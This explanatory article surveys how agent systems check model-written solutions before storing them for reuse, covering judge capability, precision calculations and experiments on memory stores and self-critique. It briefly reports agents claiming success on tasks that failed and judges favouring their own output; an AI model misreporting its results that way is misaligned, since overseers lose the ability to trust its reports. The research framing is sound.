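# Checking a model's solutions before storing them for reuse: how capable the judge must be, and when self-evaluation fails

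## What it means for one model to approve another's solution

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. Many agents save their solutions and reuse them for similar tasks. People rarely have time to read all the solutions, so another language model often decides which are good enough to keep. A common rule is that this judge should be at least as capable as the model that wrote the solution. Whether the rule works depends on how often the judge approves wrong solutions, which its skill at solving problems only partly predicts.

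Here, the generator is the model that produces a solution, and the judge is the model or program that decides whether it is correct. Papers also call the judge a verifier, evaluator, checker or critic. Self-evaluation means that one model does both jobs.

### Why agents keep solutions, and what a wrong one costs

A language model's parameters stay fixed between tasks, so solving a task today does not help the model solve it again tomorrow. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives the example of a debugging assistant that relearns the layout of a codebase every Monday and then retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday. The remedy is to keep solutions in a store outside the model. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Yubo Li, 2026) reviews 124 papers on such stores, 103 of them from the first five months of 2026. The stored items include program code, written instructions and workflow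 graphs.

One reason to store solutions is speed. In *PreAct*, Bojie Li (2026) built an agent that operates ordinary software through the screen and turns each successful run into a small program. Replaying the program was 8 to 13 times as fast as a fresh attempt, without calling a language model at each step. Stored solutions can also help a cheap model use what an expensive one has worked out. In *Learning by Doing*, Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe a service, sold by their company Zep, that writes procedures from a strong model's successful runs. Given those procedures, three weaker models passed 4.5 to 18.8 percentage points more of the same tasks.

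All of this assumes that the stored solution was right. Researchers can check this on a benchmark because it comes with ground truth, either a known correct answer or an evaluator program that inspects the final state and scores it. Before storing a program, PreAct resets the environment, runs the program again and uses the benchmark's evaluator to check whether the task is done. Outside a benchmark there is usually no evaluator, and running the program again may be harmful. Li points out, for example, that repeating "submit the payment" pays twice.

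An agent's own report is weak evidence of success, since agents sometimes report success on tasks that failed. Chalef and colleagues therefore record the reported outcome separately from the evidence for it, which they grade as absent, self-reported or independent. Independent evidence comes from a tool, an authorised person or an outside system such as a test suite, and only successes with independent evidence can support a new procedure in their service. However, the service confirms only who submitted the evidence, not whether it is true.

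A wrong solution that is stored for reuse spoils every task that retrieves it, as with a program in the PreAct experiments that filled in a contact form and pressed Save but left no contact behind. Reusing it also removes the chance of getting the task right by trying again. A generator that succeeds 60% of the time would have solved most of the later tasks from scratch, whereas a faulty program fails on all of them. Throwing away a correct solution does little more harm than making the generator solve the task once more. The two errors should therefore be weighted very differently, and a judge with high average accuracy may still approve too many wrong solutions.

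### The scheme, step by step

In its general form the procedure has six steps:

1. The generator produces a solution.
2. The system stores the solution as provisional, meaning that it does not yet count as trusted for reuse.
3. The system chooses a judge whose capability on this kind of task is at least the generator's.
4. The judge reads the task and the solution, without an answer key, and gives a verdict. Often it also gives a score for how sure it is.
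5. A confidence gate compares the score with a set threshold, which can be strict or lenient.
6. The system promotes the solution to trusted status, rejects it, or escalates it to a stronger judge or a person.

Capability in the third step means a model's own success rate at solving the kind of problem in question. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured it by drawing 64 attempts from each model on each problem and counting the correct ones. A high general ranking is no substitute, because a top-ranked model can still be mediocre at, say, spreadsheet formulas.

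Systems differ most in how they promote stored solutions, and several rely partly on results from later use as well as on the judge. *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026) describes a robot system in which a new skill starts as "experimental" and becomes "verified" after at least three uses with a success rate of at least 50%. The system marks a skill as deprecated after ten or more uses with a success rate of 20% or less. Zep's service is more cautious. A procedure is "provisional" when backed by one solved task, "corroborated" when backed by two or more, and "established" only when its trust value passes a threshold. The trust value is the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the procedure's success rate, so it stays low until evidence builds up. Two successes in three uses would make a robot skill verified but would give a Zep procedure a trust value of only about 0.21. Ten successes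 in ten uses would give about 0.72. Candidates that fail Zep's automatic checks wait for human review.

*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a paper on robots that write their own control programs, points out that an agent keeps any solution that passes its acceptance test. The paper also shows that a correct solution may not be fit for reuse. In its example, a robot learns to pick up a moka pot by approaching the handle from a different angle. The repair is sound, but a different handle, camera or robot may need another approach. A judge that checks the solution only against the original task has not tested whether it works in those other cases.

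### Four kinds of judge

A generator is always at least as capable as itself, so the capability rule permits self-evaluation, which needs no second model. One risk is correlated errors, meaning mistakes that generator and judge tend to make on the same problems. A model that wrongly treats a function as sorting in ascending order will write the bug and then approve it. Favouritism is a separate risk. *GREP* (2026), a method for scoring computer-generated rooms, used the model GPT-5.6 Sol both as its judge and as one of the generators under evaluation. The paper lists this as a limitation because language models can recognise and favour their own output. A second judge scored only six scenes, too few to establish whether any favouritism occurred.

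Practitioners are less strict about using a separate judge. The guide *Can I use the same model for both the main task* does not recommend one by default, as long as the check is narrow and the judge's verdicts agree with human labels.

A judge of equal capability from a different developer also satisfies the rule, and it is more likely to make different mistakes. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) builds on this idea. A second model reads the generator's answer in a single pass, without generating text, and its internal probabilities are used to score whether the answer is right. The paper favors this method over self-assessment by small models, which it describes as known to be unreliable.

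Most people who state the rule have a stronger judge in mind. Zhou and colleagues describe using the strongest available model as current practice, and attribute it to the assumption that a model judges solutions to a problem about as well as it solves the problem. A stronger judge is expensive, and none exists for the most capable generator. A weaker judge breaks the rule, and can be useful only if checking a solution takes less skill than finding it.

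### Is checking easier than solving?

For some tasks, checking a solution is plainly easier than finding one. RSA-896 is a 270-digit number, published as a challenge to find its two prime factors. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, reports factoring it in September 2026 with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, the work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. Anyone can check the result by multiplying the two factors on a laptop, which takes well under a second and requires no knowledge of how to find them. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) finds the clearest case of the same advantage in formal proof checkers, which are programs that test every step of a proof written in a strict logical language.

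The work of checking an answer does not simply grow with the work of solving the problem. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) used puzzles that vary the two separately. Solving eight linear equations in eight unknowns takes a long elimination, but a single equation that fails to balance refutes a proposed answer. Confirming an answer means trying all eight equations, which is still less work than solving them. The paper's deep logic puzzles reverse this pattern. A model can feasibly solve them, but refuting a wrong answer means working through many clues.

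Judging an answer may not be easier than generating one when facts change over time. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. As intuition suggests, the models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could produce it. But when the researchers continued training with a changed answer, the models became better at generating than at judging: they produced the new answer but still accepted the old one as well. A judge with this weakness could approve out-of-date solutions in a store, which are exactly what it ought to catch.

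*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes tasks that a judge can check from the request alone, tasks that it can check with some extra context, and tasks where the right answer depends on something the request does not determine. The paper proves that no deterministic judge can be perfect on the third group. Making the judge more capable does not help, because it still lacks the information it needs.

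Being able to solve a problem gives a model some protection against misjudging solutions to it, but less than the capability rule assumes. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model picked the correct one of two responses 87.7% of the time on queries where it could have fixed the error unaided, and 72.2% of the time on queries where it needed a user's feedback. However, *S2J* (2025) found that a judge with 7 billion parameters misjudged 34.9% of the problems it could solve, and a version with 32 billion parameters misjudged 24.3%.

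### What an acceptance is worth

Two rates describe a judge. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct solutions that it accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. Many papers report the true negative rate instead, which is one minus the FPR. What the owner of a store wants to know is a third quantity, precision: the share of accepted solutions that are correct. Precision depends on the generator as well as the judge. If *p* is the share of the generator's solutions that are correct, then

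precision = (*p* × TPR) / (*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR).

If a generator is right 60% of the time and a judge accepts 90% of correct solutions, then out of 100 solutions, 60 are correct and the judge accepts 54 of them. With a false positive rate of 40%, the judge also accepts 16 of the 40 wrong ones, so 54 of the 70 accepted solutions are correct, a precision of about 77%. With a false positive rate of 5%, it accepts only 2 wrong ones, and precision rises to about 96%.

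If the same two judges check 100 solutions from a generator that is right 20% of the time, each accepts 18 of the 20 correct ones. The lenient judge also accepts 32 of the 80 wrong ones, so only 36% of the solutions it stores are correct. The strict judge accepts 4 of the wrong ones, so about 82% of the solutions it stores are correct.

A shorter calculation with odds gives the same results. The prior odds are the chance that a solution is right divided by the chance that it is wrong, before anyone has judged it. The likelihood ratio is the TPR divided by the FPR. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the odds that an accepted solution is right.

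| Generator right | Judge's FPR | Prior odds | Likelihood ratio | Odds after acceptance | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.375 | 77% |
| 60% | 5% | 1.5 | 18 | 27 | 96% |
| 20% | 40% | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.5625 | 36% |
| 20% | 5% | 0.25 | 18 | 4.5 | 82% |

A likelihood ratio of 1 means that acceptance carries no information, as with a judge that approves everything. Raising the lenient judge's TPR from 90% to 100% lifts precision for the better generator only from 77% to 79%, because the judge still accepts just as many wrong solutions. A worse generator requires a judge with a much lower FPR. For 95% of stored solutions to be correct at a TPR of 90%, the FPR can be at most about 7% with the better generator and about 1.2% with the worse one.

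Correlated errors lower precision by raising the judge's FPR. Suppose the strict judge shares half of the better generator's mistakes and approves all of those, while still accepting only 5% of the rest. Its FPR on this generator's work is then 52.5%, and precision falls from 96% to 72%, below what the lenient judge achieved. The drop comes from the mistakes the two models share, not from any decline in the judge's ability to solve problems, so testing the judge on some other model's errors would not have revealed it.

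*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) argues that using one model's judgement to justify another's is circular, and that neither a better model nor a better-calibrated judge can fix this. As a claim about all model judges, this seems too strong. The odds calculation depends only on how often the judge accepts correct and wrong solutions, so a model that really accepts 90% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones provides real evidence. The argument has more force when applied to how anyone knows those two rates, because another model's opinion cannot establish them. The practitioners' guide *Can I use the same model for both the main task* recommends starting with the most capable judge available, then measuring its true positive and true negative rates on held-out examples that people have labelled. This requires some ground truth, but far less than an answer key for every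 task.

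## Agents that store all their work, approved work or only correct work

Running the same agent under several storage rules can show whether a judge's approval improves a store. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) does this with three agents. One writes code to answer clinicians' questions about electronic health records, another plans the next three seconds of a car's path, and the third identifies the type of attack behind traffic from internet-connected devices. Most of the runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

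### Four storage rules, three agents

Every agent starts with 100 or 180 worked examples from training data. For each new task, it retrieves the most similar examples (four for health records, one for driving, three for intrusion), reads them and produces a solution. Depending on the rule, it then stores nothing new (a fixed memory), every solution, only solutions that a language model approves, or only solutions that match ground truth. Xiong and colleagues describe the last rule as human evaluation, but they simulated the human by comparing each output with the known answer.

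The table gives each agent's success rate, with the final number of stored examples in brackets.

| Storage rule | Health records | Driving | Network intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory | 16.89% (100) | 40.53% (180) | 60.25% (100) |
| Store everything | 13.04% (2,411) | 32.48% (2,125) | 60.00% (1,300) |
| Store what a model approves | 31.35% (1,881) | 37.03% (1,161) | 60.67% (1,083) |
| Store what matches ground truth | 38.86% (1,012) | 50.94% (1,178) | 63.33% (860) |

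Storing only correct solutions worked best for all three agents, and storing everything worked worst, although on intrusion it trailed the fixed memory by only three tasks out of 1,200. Storing the solutions a model approved always beat storing everything, but a judge is only worth using if its store also beats the fixed memory, to which nothing is added. Approval beat the fixed memory by 14 percentage points on health records, but by only five tasks out of 1,200 on intrusion, too small a difference to mean much. On driving, it did 3.5 points worse than the fixed memory.

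The two selective stores for driving ended at nearly the same size, 1,161 and 1,178 examples, but the agent that stored only correct solutions had a success rate 14 percentage points higher. The gap therefore came from which solutions were stored rather than how many.

### Who gave the approval

The health records agent had no separate judge. According to the paper's appendix, it stored a solution whenever its own model signalled that the task was complete, which is a very crude form of self-evaluation. For driving and intrusion, a language model read the task and the solution and answered yes or no. The appendix includes the prompts but not the model's name, so readers cannot tell from the results whether a more capable judge would have avoided the loss on driving.

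The driving prompt was also lenient. The judge had to check whether the path generally headed towards the goal, stayed in the drivable area and avoided collisions, and the prompt said that minimal forward movement could be acceptable. The ground truth counted a path as correct only if it stayed close to the one in the recorded data. A path can easily meet the prompt's criteria without staying that close, so some of the wrong approvals were probably due to the prompt rather than the judge's lack of skill.

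The store sizes limit how accurate the approvals could have been. The health-record agent added 1,781 approved solutions but solved only about 750 of its 2,392 tasks. Even if it approved every correct solution, at most 42% of the additions were correct, and it accepted at least 63% of its wrong solutions. By the same calculation, at most about 75% of the additions were correct for both driving and intrusion.

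The least precise store brought the largest gain, partly because the health-record agent did so badly with its fixed memory that it had a lot of room to improve. It also read four examples at a time, so a wrong one could appear beside correct ones, and code with a wrong final answer may still show how to query the database. The driving agent read only one example at a time. Its original 180 examples were all correct, so retrieving an approved path instead of one of them could worsen its performance.

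### How a stored mistake spreads

Xiong and colleagues measured how closely each new solution resembled the examples the agent had retrieved, using a plagiarism detector for code and the distance between paths for driving. The more a new task resembled the old one, the more the new solution resembled the old solution. They call this experience-following. It makes a store useful, but the agent follows wrong examples just as readily. If the agent retrieves a wrong solution for a similar task and copies it, and the judge approves the copy, the store then holds two wrong examples that the agent may retrieve later. Cached answers carry the same risk more directly, because the system returns them without any new attempt.

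To measure the harm from errors in the stored paths, the researchers reran the driving agent with the same retrieved examples but replaced each stored path with the correct one. Success rates rose immediately under every storage rule. When the agent stored everything or relied on the model's approval, the gap in success rates between the real and corrected memory kept widening over the run. When it stored only paths that passed the ground-truth test, the gap closed, and after roughly 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with the real memory. The test accepted paths that differed somewhat from the recorded one, so small errors seem to be harmless.

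Two further results support this explanation. Once the researchers had corrected the paths, storing all of them and storing only the approved ones gave similar results, which suggests that the extra examples had done harm because they were wrong, not because there were too many. When the researchers added random errors to the fixed memory, performance dropped sharply within 500 tasks, even though no new mistakes were entering it.

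### Libraries that rely on a test or a model's verdict

The idea of an agent that builds its own library of programs dates back at least to Voyager, a 2023 system. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compares how 19 systems check a new skill before saving it. It lists Voyager's check as a unit test, which runs the program on a specific case, and Li also classes Voyager's check as a test. Other systems in the survey's comparison use a model judge, and one, Skill0, has no check. Voyager could add and refine skills but not remove them, so a skill that passed by luck could stay.

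Many tasks do not allow a test of this kind, so a model judges the work instead. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, built an agent that browses websites, fixes software and learns from its own runs without ground truth. After each run, a model labels the attempt a success or a failure. The system then draws strategies from successes and pitfalls from failures, and writes them up as short lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and some advice. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, the lessons raised the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5% to 48.8% and of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 46.7% to 53.9%.

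Ouyang and colleagues also tested how much the judge's accuracy matters. On the shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 72.7% of runs correctly. They then replaced it with simulated judges, which took the true label and flipped it at random in a set share of cases. Success rates were similar for judges that were 70%, 80% and 90% accurate, and highest when every label was right. They conclude that the method is robust to errors by the judge.

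This result may differ from the driving results because the two systems store different things. ReasoningBank stores advice, and a lesson from a misjudged run may still contain something true about the website. It also learns from failures. On the shopping tasks, the agent's success rate was 46.5% with lessons from successes alone and 49.7% with lessons from successes and failures. When the researchers gave failed runs to Agent Workflow Memory, an earlier system that stores routines for the agent to follow, its success rate fell from 44.4% to 42.2%.

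The simulated errors are also easier to tolerate than a real judge's. Random flips spread errors evenly over the tasks, so a bad lesson about one task usually sits among good lessons about similar ones. When a real judge shares the generator's misunderstandings, the bad lessons collect around the tasks where the agent will look for help, and self-assigned scores also tend to be too high. The experiment therefore shows that ReasoningBank tolerates independent errors, but provides little evidence about correlated ones.

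### Testing what a stored item does

A gate can also measure how the agent's answers change when a new item is in use, regardless of how good the item looks. *FINSKILLOPS* (Ma, Tai and colleagues, 2026) does this in a system that answers questions about the reports companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The system's skills are written instructions, each with conditions for when to apply it. One skill, for example, is to take figures from the fiscal year in the question and ignore later developments.

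When the same type of error keeps recurring, a model drafts a skill to prevent it. The system promotes the draft only if it meets three conditions:

1. Accuracy rises on a set of validation questions that show this type of error.
2. No answer in a protected set changes from correct to anything less. The protected set holds questions that the system already answered correctly, along with some high-risk ones.
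3. The skill never activates on a set of control questions that it should leave alone.

Over twelve rounds, the system proposed 33 skills and promoted six. Five of the others failed on the protected set. One restricted the system to a single table row, which prevented it from adding up rows when a question required it. Another split complex questions into steps and improved the answers it was meant to improve, but it also split simple questions and misdirected the search for evidence. A judge who read either instruction might well have found it sensible. Meanwhile, the share of answers that fell short on 200 monitoring questions dropped from 20.0% to 12.5%, partly because of changes to other parts of the system.

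In a separate experiment, Ma and colleagues removed the protected-set check. The promoted skills then produced larger gains on the errors they targeted, but they broke three protected answers, and the overall score on the in-house benchmark fell from 4.55 to 4.32 out of 5. The difference on two public benchmarks was too small to distinguish from chance. The check mostly prevents side effects, which a test on the target problem alone will not detect.

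The system still needs reference answers for a few hundred questions, after which it can apply the skills to new questions without them. DeepSeek-V3.2 writes the answers, and Qwen3-Max judges each one against a reference answer and a list of key points. With that help, Qwen3-Max agreed with two human annotators on whether an answer was correct in about 92% of cases. The planned review by financial experts was never staffed, so high-risk skills passed that step by default.

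Rules of this kind can also accept changes that scored well by chance. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains*, studied four methods in which a model repeatedly revises an agent's memory system and keeps a revision if the score goes up. The methods evaluate each version only once. When the researchers re-evaluated unchanged versions, the scores varied, and at least half of the accepted improvements were within the range of this noise. In one system, MemPro, about a third of the initial failures became successes when the unchanged system was run again.

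The judge caused little of this instability. Judging the same MemPro answers twice changed 0.4% of the verdicts, whereas generating new answers changed 7.5% of the outcomes. A single successful run can therefore overstate how well a revision works, even when the judge's verdict is correct. Fang and colleagues suggest keeping a revision only if it repairs more questions than it breaks, ignoring changes that disappear on a second evaluation. This rule and two related changes raised accuracy on unseen questions by about 3 to 5 points.

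### Promotion that can be reversed

Because each type of check misses something, many systems do not make a single yes-or-no decision. Besides provisional and promoted items, Li describes quarantined ones, which stay on record but which the agent is not allowed to use until they have been reviewed. A demoted item has lost its trusted status, usually because of poor results, and may go back on trial or be taken out of use.

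A system can also roll back a change, restoring the earlier version. PSN, a system in Li's survey, does this to a tentative change if success on three recent tasks drops by more than 20%. With so few tasks, a single unlucky failure can trigger a rollback, so the rule catches damage quickly but will also discard some good changes.

*SkillForge* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that promotes and demotes skills in a written library while a model uses them during reinforcement learning. The system tracks the success rate of the tasks in which each skill appears. A new skill begins on trial and becomes active after a minimum number of uses, whatever the results. If its success rate reaches 70% over enough uses, it becomes stable. A stable skill whose rate falls below a lower threshold returns to active, and the system retires an active skill whose rate falls lower still. The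 gap between the thresholds keeps a skill from changing status after every good or bad run.

Of the skills the system retired, 57.2% had once been stable. On average, the success rate of a retired skill had peaked at 67% and then dropped by 28 points. Ge and colleagues explain that the model outgrew advice that had helped it earlier. An agent whose model stays fixed would not have this problem, but its skills can still go out of date when websites, software or rules change. No judge, however capable, could have foreseen the decline when the skill was new.

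Agents need good judgement to delete stored examples as much as to add them. Xiong and colleagues let their agents delete examples that had been retrieved at least five times with poor average results. When results were judged against ground truth, success rose from 39% to 43% on health records, from 51% to 52% on driving and from 63% to 68% on intrusion. When the model judged the results, it deleted good examples, having already let in wrong ones. Success on health records rose by less than a point, driving fell from 37% to 34%, and intrusion fell from 61% to 53%, well below the fixed memory.

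Leaving a skill library unmaintained can also hurt performance. Li reports that AutoRefine's pass rate on travel-planning tasks fell from 35.6% to 31.1% when its developers switched off the regular merging and deletion of skills. The library became 4.5 times as large, and the share the agent used fell from 71% to 8%. Checking skills before storing them can matter even more. In another system, CoEvoSkills, removing the model that checked new skills cut the pass rate from 71.1% to 41.1%.

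### Damage from repeated rewriting

Some systems store general lessons instead of the original solutions. After every few tasks, a model condenses the new experience into lessons and rewrites the existing ones to fit. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, found that this can ruin a store even when everything that goes into it is correct.

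Their clearest experiment used 19 puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a benchmark in which the solver works out a hidden rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. GPT-5.4 could solve all 19 without any memory. The researchers then gave it the correct solutions one at a time, and it updated its written lessons after each. By the tenth pass through the puzzles, it solved only 52.6% of them when using the lessons. When it wrote lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle after 50 rounds of refreshing the lessons. The solutions were the same in both cases, so the decline came from repeatedly rewriting the lessons one solution at a time.

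A larger test makes it unlikely that the decline was due to one unlucky run. Without memory, GPT-5.4 could solve each of 33 puzzles in at least one of ten attempts. It could solve only 22 of them after one pass of rewriting and 20 after ten passes. Zhang and colleagues trace the decline to three errors. The model merges lessons from puzzles that only look alike, drops the conditions under which a lesson holds, and, when the puzzles are too similar, writes rules that fit only those puzzles.

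More capable models also have this problem. The researchers gave four 2026 models full control over their own memory, letting them inspect, revise and delete anything in it, and measured their accuracy over 400 steps.

| Model | No memory | Best with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

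All four models improved at first and then declined, and only Claude Sonnet 5 finished better than it started. GPT-5.5 was by far the best at solving the puzzles on its own, but it did not edit its own notes reliably. Its memory raised its score by only two points at the peak, and it ended ten points below its starting level.

A judge's approval of a solution doesn't cover later summaries of it, so a system that rewrites its stored solutions needs to check the new versions too. It also helps to keep the originals. When Zhang and colleagues let agents choose between keeping a solved example, deleting it and condensing it into a lesson, the agents mostly kept the examples, and they were twice as accurate as agents that had to condense everything. Agents that couldn't condense at all did just as well. But the store then keeps growing, and a model can read only a limited amount of it at once.

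## Models that critique their own plans and puzzle answers

The simplest choice of judge is the model that wrote the solution. Two influential papers from 2023 reported that models could improve their answers by criticising them, which suggested that self-evaluation might be good enough to decide what to store. Later experiments showed that some of these gains depended on an answer key. Without one, GPT-4 and its contemporaries often abandoned correct answers and approved wrong ones.

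### Early gains from self-critique

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) tested a loop in which a model writes an answer, then gives itself feedback and revises the answer up to four times. Across seven tasks and three OpenAI models, the loop raised scores by about 20 points on average. The largest gains came on writing tasks with no single right answer. On school maths problems, where an answer is either right or wrong, the loop added at most 0.2 points.

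This is because the model's feedback on its own answers was almost always positive. ChatGPT solved 74.8% of the maths problems at the first attempt, but its feedback said that everything looked good in 94% of cases. Even if it approved every correct answer, it must also have approved about three quarters of the wrong ones. When an outside source told the model which answers were wrong, the gain rose to more than five points.

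*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent with something closer to a store. After a failed attempt, the agent writes a short reflection on what went wrong and reads it before trying again. It completed 130 of 134 tasks in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household chores such as finding a spatula in a drawer. Its accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles.

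However, between attempts, a program compared each HotpotQA answer with the correct one and told the agent whether it had succeeded, so the agent did not have to work out which answers were wrong. The agent never saw the correct answers, but it retried only the questions it had failed, so it could not replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

### What the answer key was doing

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested the same kind of loop with and without this help. A model answered a question, then reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the researchers used ground truth to stop the loop as soon as the answer was correct. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The questions included school maths problems from GSM8K and multiple-choice questions about everyday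 situations from CommonSenseQA.

| Model and benchmark | First answer | With the answer key | Without it, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

With the answer key, accuracy can only go up, even without any skill at self-correction. On CommonSenseQA, which has five options per question, a program that picked at random among the untried options would fix half of GPT-3.5's wrong answers in two rounds and reach 87.9% accuracy, almost as high as the model's.

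On one GSM8K problem, GPT-3.5 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one after reviewing its own work. The problem asks how much Terry spends on yogurt in 30 days if he eats two a day and four cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly reasoned that he spends $2.50 a day, or $75 in total. When told to review this answer and find problems with it, GPT-3.5 claimed to have found a mistake, although there was none. It again calculated a daily cost of $2.50, but multiplied it by the 15 packs of four that Terry needs instead of by the 30 days, and got $37.50. When asked to improve its answer based on the problems it had found, it gave $37.50 again. If the answer key had been used to decide when to stop, the loop would have ended at $75.

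The instruction to find problems may have caused some of the damage, since it implies that problems exist. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to verify whether its answer was correct and explain why, its GSM8K accuracy fell only from 91.5% to 91.0%. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) also found that models gave up correct answers because the prompt said they had been wrong, not because of the critique's content. Without that statement, GPT-4T and GPT-5.2 kept all of their correct answers, although the test used only 20 from each model.

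Huang and colleagues found a different problem with one of the Self-Refine results. The task was to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but only the feedback prompt made clear that the model had to use all of them. When the researchers put this requirement in the original instructions, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the concepts on its first attempt, and self-critique then reduced this to 75.1%.

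### GPT-4 on three kinds of puzzle

School maths was already easy for GPT-4, so it left little room for improvement. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, chose three harder tasks in which a short program can check any answer:

- In the Game of 24, the solver combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. For 1, 1, 4 and 6, multiplying them all works.
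- In graph colouring, the solver colours the points of a network, using a limited number of colours, so that no two linked points match.
- In Blocksworld, the solver plans a series of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks. A second version, Mystery Blocksworld, has the same logic but disguises it with unrelated words, so that picking up a block becomes "attack".

The researchers gave GPT-4 100 problems of each kind. In the self-critique condition, GPT-4 proposed a solution, then judged it in response to a separate prompt. If it judged the solution correct, the loop stopped. Otherwise it tried again with the critique and all its earlier attempts in the prompt, for up to 15 rounds. In the second condition, a sound checker judged the solutions instead and reported the first error. A sound checker is a program that applies the puzzle's rules and is always right. In the third condition, GPT-4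 received no feedback and answered the same prompt repeatedly until the sound checker accepted an answer.

| Task | One attempt | Self-critique | Sound checker with feedback | Up to 15 guesses, sound checker | Up to 25 guesses, sound checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% | 72% |
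| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% | 14% |

GPT-4's self-critique helped only on ordinary Blocksworld. Repeated guessing with a sound checker beat self-critique on every task, so GPT-4 could often produce a correct solution but could not recognise it. Taking the most common of 15 answers, which needs no judge, did about as well as a single attempt.

### Judging, writing a critique and using it

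Stechly and colleagues divide self-critique into three abilities: judging whether a solution is correct, writing a critique that identifies the fault, and using a critique to produce a better solution. To test judging, they gave GPT-4 a mixture of its own solutions and others they constructed, some correct and some wrong. The table adds the false negative rate, the share of correct solutions that the judge rejects. The last column applies the precision formula to GPT-4's first attempts, assuming the judge's error rates would be the same on them.

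| Task | False positive rate | False negative rate | Estimated precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% | 20.7% | 29% |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% | 95.8% | 11% |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% | 15.5% | 75% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% | 97.1% | too few acceptances |

The loop failed on graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld mainly because GPT-4 rejected nearly every correct solution and continued until time ran out. Rejecting a correct solution does less harm to a store than accepting a wrong one, but GPT-4's low false positive rates did not make it a useful filter here, because it accepted hardly any solutions. In graph colouring it approved 5 of 118 correct solutions and 25 of 382 wrong ones, so its approval was no evidence that a solution was right.

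GPT-4's judging looked best on Blocksworld, but it approved its own mistakes more often than the average suggests. Of 100 of its own plans, it approved 53 of the 55 correct ones and 17 of the 45 wrong ones. It rejected all 100 random plans but approved 30 of 100 plans that contained an impossible move, so much of the difficulty probably came from how subtle the errors were rather than who made them.

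In one Blocksworld run, the goal was a tower with the orange block at the bottom, then red, blue and yellow. GPT-4 rejected its first two plans and declared its third valid. Every move in the third plan was legal, but it would have built the tower in the order red, blue, orange, yellow, so it did not reach the goal.

GPT-4 was much worse at writing critiques than at judging. Of the 40 Blocksworld plans it wrote that contained an impossible move, it rejected 25, but it never identified what was wrong with the move. In graph colouring, it often invented links between points. In one attempt from a run printed in the paper, the only fault was that points 3 and 11 were linked and had the same colour. GPT-4's critique missed this fault and reported three others, all involving links that did not exist. Recolouring point 3 would have solved the puzzle, but GPT-4 recoloured ten of the 14 points, and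 the new attempt had two faults.

To test whether GPT-4 could use a good critique, Stechly and colleagues varied how much feedback the sound checker gave. On graph colouring, GPT-4 solved 38% of the puzzles when told only that an answer was wrong, 37% when told the first error and 34% when told every error. The researchers conclude that the content of a critique matters little, but in their Blocksworld tests, naming the first error raised accuracy from 60% to 87%, higher than GPT-4 reached with 25 guesses and no feedback. Storing a solution requires only a verdict, so a model that writes poor critiques could still be a good judge.

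### Checking one step at a time

The same model can judge far better when it has to write out its checks. When Stechly and colleagues asked GPT-4 to reason step by step before giving its verdict, its false positive rate on the Game of 24 fell from 10.4% to 0.2% and its false negative rate from 20.7% to 4.3%. By the same formula as before, precision rises from 29% to 96%. The full loop then solved 32% of the puzzles instead of 3%, though the cost of judging more than doubled. GPT-4 found a solution in only 5% of its first attempts, so here it could judge answers well without reliably solving the puzzles.

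Other tasks improved less. In graph colouring, GPT-4 still rejected 60% of correct solutions, and the loop solved none of the puzzles. In Blocksworld, precision rose to about 87%, but the loop's success rate fell from 55% to 53%.

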